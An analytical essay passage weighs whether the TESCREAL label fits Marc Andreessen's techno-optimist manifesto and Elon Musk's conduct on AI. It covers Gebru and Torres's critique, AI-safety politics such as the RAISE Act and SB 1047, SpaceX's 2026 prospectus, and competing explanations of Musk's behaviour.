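The first reason is sound. For the second, Gebru and Torres rely heavily on a heading, "Becoming Technological Supermen". Beneath it, Andreessen recommends technical education, practical skills and working in teams. He does paraphrase a line by the Italian futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, replacing poetry with technology as the "violent assault" on unknown forces. Readers have good reason to find that disturbing, but Italian futurism is not one of the seven ideologies.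 The June essay is better evidence for Gebru and Torres's charge about IQ. In it, Andreessen calls the benefits of human intelligence the "most validated core conclusion of social science", but he proposes using AI to give everyone more intelligence.

Gebru discussed the manifesto with the sociologist Alex Hanna in April 2024, on a podcast from their research institute, DAIR. Hanna said that accelerationists oppose the existential-risk camp but share its belief that AI is extremely powerful. Gebru thought the manifesto's talk of limitless growth sounded exactly like the extropians, who made "boundless expansion" one of their principles, and she wondered whether e/acc's founders knew of them. The passage about living in the stars reminded her of cosmism.

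The two hosts differed on the "murder" passage. Gebru compared it with the longtermist idea that it is wrong to prevent happy digital people from existing. Hanna replied that Andreessen means people who could die soon for lack of an AI tool, which makes it "a slightly different type of fake murder". Gebru ended up calling the two arguments cousins. Hanna's distinction is important because a person who dies in a car crash loses a life, while a digital person who is never created does not. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore accept Andreessen's argument. Ethan Zuckerman blurred the distinction in Prospect when he wrote that, for Andreessen, anyone who slows AI has the blood of "future generations" on their hands.

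Gebru and Hanna also read his remark about depopulation as a version of the great replacement theory, the racist belief that other peoples are displacing white people. The wording doesn't support this. Andreessen writes that developed societies are depopulating "across cultures", and later that technology does not care about anyone's ethnicity or race. (He also writes that the world's population "may already be shrinking", when it was growing by tens of millions a year.)

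Overall, Gebru considered the manifesto "a family infight". In her view, Bostrom and Yudkowsky alternate between utopia and apocalypse, and Andreessen was attacking them during an apocalyptic phase. She said he was "not even addressing us", meaning critics like herself. But he was attacking Gebru's field as well as Yudkowsky's. His list of enemies includes "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", and he had already devoted a section of a June essay to people who worry about algorithmic bias.

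The statistician Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in Andreessen's manifesto and agreed with 84 per cent of them. He thought most of the rest were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where AI's existential risk is concerned. A person can therefore agree with most of the manifesto and still side with AI-risk advocates on existential risk, the question that divides the two camps.

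### Stagnation as an existential risk

Torres has also suggested that Andreessen fears existential risk as much as his opponents do, but sees the "decels", the people who want to slow technology down, as its source. If so, the two camps are more alike than they appear, because each is trying to save humanity's future.

The manifesto contains some support for the label. Andreessen writes that a society which stops growing faces "degradation, collapse, and ultimately death". Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a type of existential catastrophe, so a longtermist could classify what Andreessen fears as an existential risk.

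The harms Andreessen attributes to decels are delays that people can reverse, whereas an existential catastrophe is permanent. His main example is nuclear power, which he says the precautionary principle held back in "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Yet he also says we can build the missing reactors "anytime we decide we want to". He thinks the upward spiral of technology and markets has continued for centuries despite "Communists and Luddites", and he proposes to win over his opponents by explaining that their fears are unwarranted. When a16z reissued its June 2023 conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), it summarised his view as being that fears of existential catastrophe are "misplaced". Torres has found a similarity in rhetoric, and probably in intensity, but Andreessen does not share the belief behind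 AI-risk advocates' priorities.

### What Andreessen meant by "TESCREAList"

Zuckerman wrote that Andreessen had "embraced" the term TESCREAL, which suggests a sincere endorsement. Parts of Andreessen's profile support that reading. "Embracer of variance" echoes the manifesto's "We believe in embracing variance", and "AI accelerationist" echoes "We believe in accelerationism". If Andreessen meant those descriptions sincerely, he may also have meant the TESCREAL label beside them.

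But Gebru and Torres invented TESCREAL as a criticism, and people often adopt an insult to make it less hurtful. "Cyberpunk activist" also sounds playful as a description of a billionaire investor. Gebru says that Andreessen has blocked her on Twitter. Taken literally, the word TESCREAL would commit him to effective altruism and longtermism, yet nine days before Torres's article appeared he had described much of the AI-risk movement as a cult. He left the word out of the manifesto, the fullest statement of his beliefs.

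Andreessen was probably both joking and describing himself. The joke works only if enough of the description is true, and he does believe in accelerating technology, boundless growth and a future in space. He is not known to have explained why he used the word or removed it. His profile shows that he knew of the label and didn't mind it, but it is weak evidence of how closely his beliefs match all seven ideologies.

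### Other replies

Neither Verdon nor bayeslord is known to have replied to the label. Verdon has acknowledged overlaps with effective altruism and cosmism when discussing them separately. In July 2026 he gave a long interview to the physicist Steve Hsu for the documentary *Machine God*. Hsu's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* lists chapter titles including "Hyperstition vs AI Doom", "Doomers Power Centralization" and "Debating Doom Narratives". ("Hyperstition" is a word from Nick Land's circle for an idea that helps make itself true.) The opponents in these titles are AI-risk advocates, and none of the titles refers to TESCREAL.

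Giulio Prisco responded most warmly, taking e/acc's kinship with extropianism and cosmism as a compliment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had the opposite reaction from the AI-risk side, saying "I've never in my life met a cosmist". Their responses suggest that people who like the older, more exuberant ideologies at the front of the acronym are most comfortable with the label, while those who came in through rationalism or effective altruism find it strange.

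When an article in Scientific American linked technology billionaires to TESCREAL, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended them, arguing that they had done a great deal to advance society. This may be true, but it does not show that the label is wrong, because an entrepreneur can advance society and still hold all seven beliefs.

### From manifesto to politics

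In July 2024, Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained on a podcast why they were backing Donald Trump for president. They said they would support any candidate who favoured their agenda for "little tech", and they complained about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. Mike Masnick of Techdirt noticed how much time they spent talking about meetings. They had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but not Biden. Horowitz said they had asked "at least a half a dozen times" to see the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was pursuing cryptocurrency firms. Masnick argued in June 2026 that Trump was shutting down AI, and that the investors had wanted access and power all along.

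If Masnick is right, neither the seven ideologies nor the manifesto explains much about Andreessen's choice of candidate. As a large investor in cryptocurrency, he had ordinary reasons to want a different regulator. Zuckerman considers both accelerationists and AI-risk advocates sincere, and Andreessen may be too, but his beliefs are hard to separate from his financial interests.

The money soon went into the dispute over AI safety. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that started with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. That November, the network chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill requiring developers of the most powerful models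 to publish safety plans, and AI-risk advocates had supported it.

Gebru had predicted on the podcast that the two camps would "shake hands over a couple of million dollars" and be fine. Leading the Future began with at least fifty times that sum and spent its first months trying to defeat a politician the other camp admired. Torres's version of the claim is harder to test, because any amount of hostility is consistent with the view that "family disputes can be vicious", but that also means it can't be used to predict how the two camps will behave. A simpler rule, that investors in AI will oppose restrictions on it, would have predicted where both Andreessen's firm and Brockman put their money.

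The claim that accelerationists and AI-risk advocates belong to one family could still affect politics if legislators believe it. After the midterm elections, Torres (2026) wrote in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* that they were founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped to influence the young progressives entering Congress. Legislators who took the institute's name at face value would distrust Yudkowsky as much as Andreessen. In their next vote on a bill like the RAISE Act, however, they would find many AI-risk advocates on their own side and Andreessen's firm on the other.

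## Elon Musk as a test of the label

In March 2023 Musk set up an AI company, xAI, and signed a letter asking the industry to pause. Gebru and Torres count him as a TESCREAList, and he is a harder case for the label than Andreessen, who has only wanted AI built faster. Musk is good evidence that accelerationists and AI-risk advocates belong to one family if one ideology explains both of his decisions, but not if the label would have fitted him whatever he did.

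### Musk's ties to the bundle

In August 2022 Musk recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". The two men already knew each other. Text messages made public in the lawsuit over Musk's purchase of Twitter show that MacAskill offered to introduce Musk to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner in the deal, and that Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money".

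The same year, Musk shared Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written". Bostrom argues that for each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies, at least a hundred trillion people who could have lived there never will. But the galaxies will last for billions of years and extinction is permanent, so he concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

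An accelerationist could quote the first half of that argument, but the conclusion is that safety matters far more than speed. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at "about 10% or 20%". By Bostrom's arithmetic, lowering that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay longer than our species has existed. Either Musk does not apply the paper's argument to AI, or he thinks that waiting would not lower the risk.

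His companies provide more of the evidence. In October 2021 he said he would use his money "to get humanity to Mars and preserve the light of consciousness". He co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and says its long-term purpose is a symbiosis between people and AI. He has also called population collapse "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming", a view that the writer Dave Troy traces to TESCREAL ideas. That last link is weak, because governments from Hungary to South Korea decided to pay people to have children without drawing on longtermism.

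All this easily qualifies Musk as "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. But he is a doubtful case under Torres's later, stricter test, which requires believing that we ought to create a posthuman species. Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds, and that he accepted the charge. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". He passes the test only if a person with a Neuralink implant counts as a member of a new species.

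### Warning about AI and building it

Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". The next year he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research and co-founded OpenAI, partly because he feared that Google would control AGI. By 2023 he had been warning about AI and paying people to build it for eight years, so the events of that year did not mark a change in his position.

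Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. He announced the company in July, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. In April he had argued that AI could be made safe by making it want to understand the universe, since such an AI would be unlikely to annihilate humans, who are an interesting part of it. Being interesting offers little protection, however, since biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments.

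When Musk gave his odds of 10 or 20 per cent in March 2024, he added that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one. He has nevertheless supported regulation more consistently than most people who run AI companies. He told American governors in 2017 that AI was a rare case in which regulators should act before something went wrong. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including his own, though he described the decision as "a tough call". Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI but refused the rest, which it considered harmful to innovation.

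### The 2026 prospectus

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, told investors that AI was "rapidly converging toward AGI". The company argued that once AGI exists, its value will come from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence", which requires enormous amounts of cheap computing power. SpaceX proposes to supply that computing power, eventually from solar-powered satellites.

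The prospectus contains the best evidence for Torres's view of Musk. It gives the company's mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". One sentence predicts a "perpetually expanding" civilization that reaches Kardashev Type II, using all the energy of the Sun, while helping to safeguard humanity "against existential risk". The company thus treats Verdon's goal of expansion as compatible with Bostrom's goal of reducing existential risk.

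That part of the document does not list AI as an existential threat. SpaceX mentions the "hazards of a harsh and vast universe" and the fate of the dinosaurs, and it wants AI to avoid "terrestrial resource depletion and instability". A colony on Mars could survive an asteroid that struck the Earth, but it would be a poor refuge from a hostile superintelligence, which could build rockets to reach it. The Kardashev target also has little to do with the business plan. SpaceX's long-term goal is to manufacture a terawatt of computing hardware a year, and at that rate it would take nearly 400 trillion years to make enough hardware to use the Sun's whole output.

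Critics have used SpaceX's prospectus to apply the label to Musk again. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, argues that the company's pitch depends on the imminent arrival of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", and that TESCREAL beliefs have become a cult with real power. She quotes Musk's prediction at Davos in January that within five years "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively". The Davos remark supports her reading better than the prospectus does. The prospectus's passage on AGI is about productivity and the cost of computing, and doesn't mention sentience. Maréchal also takes "the light of consciousness" to include machine minds, but SpaceX uses the phrase when explaining why humans need a second planet.

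### What Gebru and Torres conclude

Gebru and Torres trace both warning about AGI and building it to the same belief in its power, so on their view Musk did not contradict himself by signing the pause letter. In a reply published nine days after the date on the letter, Gebru and three colleagues described its writers as preoccupied with a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

Gebru and Torres have also said that Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency serve TESCREAL aims, above all through Musk. The political scientist Filip Bialy made a similar argument before the election in *Trust in artificial intelligence makes Trump/Vance a transhumanist ticket*, published in The Loop. Musk had influence through the more than $250 million he spent on the election and through the Department of Government Efficiency, which he ran until May 2025 and which cut federal spending and staff.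 Trump also revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, as accelerationists had hoped.

The rest of the record fits the claim badly. Musk boasted of feeding the United States Agency for International Development "into the wood chipper". The agency paid for malaria and HIV programmes, which effective altruists consider among the best uses of money, so one of his most consequential acts in government was a disaster by the standards of the "EA" in TESCREAL. The executive order that Trump revoked had required companies to share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models with the government, a requirement that AI-risk advocates wanted. The presidency served accelerationists' aims in AI policy, but the claim that it served the whole bundle assumes that the bundle has a single set of aims, which is the point in dispute.

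Musk is not known to have answered the term TESCREAL, either to accept it, as Andreessen did for a while, or to reject it.

### Compatible beliefs or an empty label

Musk shows that one person can believe that AGI might kill everyone and still hurry to build it. He reasons that if somebody will build AGI anyway, and the result depends on who does, a person who fears it has a motive to build it first. OpenAI began with much the same idea.

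But this reasoning does not depend on any of the seven ideologies. The physicist Leo Szilard was horrified by the prospect of an atomic bomb, but he thought Germany might build one. In 1939 he therefore drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to speed up its work on uranium. Szilard did not need a theory of posthuman destiny to fear the weapon and still want the United States to develop it quickly. Musk's case proves that one person can hold both attitudes, but not that they have a common source.

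The opposite worry is that the label fits Musk too easily. If he signs a pause letter he is a TESCREAList of the doomer kind, and if he builds a data centre he is one of the accelerationist kind. How much a piece of conduct supports the label depends on a ratio:

P(conduct | he is a TESCREAList) / P(conduct | he is not)

Musk's conduct is evidence for the label only if people who fit the label are more likely to act that way than people who don't. His 2014 statement that AI was the biggest existential threat was strong evidence, because few people outside these movements talked that way. Such conduct was much weaker evidence by 2026, when large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and their executives discussed AGI on earnings calls. Building a data centre is now almost no evidence that someone shares these movements' ideas.

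So the label has a little predictive value. It implies that Musk will treat AGI as momentous and will want to settle space, and he could have proved it wrong by dismissing AGI as ordinary software. But it does not help predict whether he will support a pause, a safety bill or a president who opposes both, which are the questions on which accelerationists and AI-risk advocates disagree.

### Rival explanations

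The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff offer a different account in *Muskism: A Guide for the Perplexed*, published in April 2026. They begin with apartheid South Africa, where Musk grew up, and with what they call its "fortress futurism," the belief that a state under siege could engineer its society through high technology and become self-sufficient. They argue that Musk's companies follow this model, and that he wants to make the state depend on him rather than abolish it.

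The prospectus supports them on both points. SpaceX wants to own its rockets, satellites, data centres and chip factories, and says that "control of the physical stack" will decide the future of AI. In 2025 it launched 11 of the American government's 12 medium and heavy national security missions, and all five of the government's crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. The TESCREAL label doesn't predict any of this. The South African origin is harder to establish, since Henry Ford, who grew up in Michigan, also tried to make everything from steel to finished cars on one site. Giles Whittell, reviewing the book in The Observer, found it illuminating in parts but "too clever by half".

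Slobodian and Tarnoff also offer an explanation for Musk's swings between paradise and doom. They argue that he needs ever larger promises to hold investors' attention because his fortune is in his own companies, and that he describes whatever he opposes as apocalyptic. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) similarly responds to Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036" by comparing him to a preacher who announces the millennium and then passes round the collection plate.

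Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, accept the TESCREAL label and add the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as a source of inspiration. The novels portray a society of abundance run by benevolent superintelligences. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, and he named his family office Excession, after one of the books. The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, does evil for good ends, and Boucher and McAvan argue that a careless reader can take this as permission to cause harm now in the name of a better future. But they also report that Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic admire the novels, so a taste for them cannot explain what Musk does differently from these rivals.

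Commercial interest explains much of Musk's conduct on AI. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while xAI, which did not yet have a model, caught up. SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, 93 per cent of it in AI, although its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a direct competitor, is paying the company $1.25 billion a month for computing power, a deal that is easier to explain as business than as part of an effort to defend against rival AI developers.

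Fortune (2026) reports that some of Musk's pay depends on a Mars colony of at least a million people. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that its plans for settlements and orbital data centres rely on unproven technology.

Self-interest explains the early years less well, because Musk seems to have believed in settling Mars and feared AI before either was good for business. When he founded SpaceX in 2002, he thought it would probably fail, and there were safer ways to invest the money he had made from PayPal. When he warned about AI in 2014, he was not running an AI company that stood to gain from public alarm. His support for SB 1047 is also hard to explain by self-interest, because the bill would have bound xAI along with its competitors.
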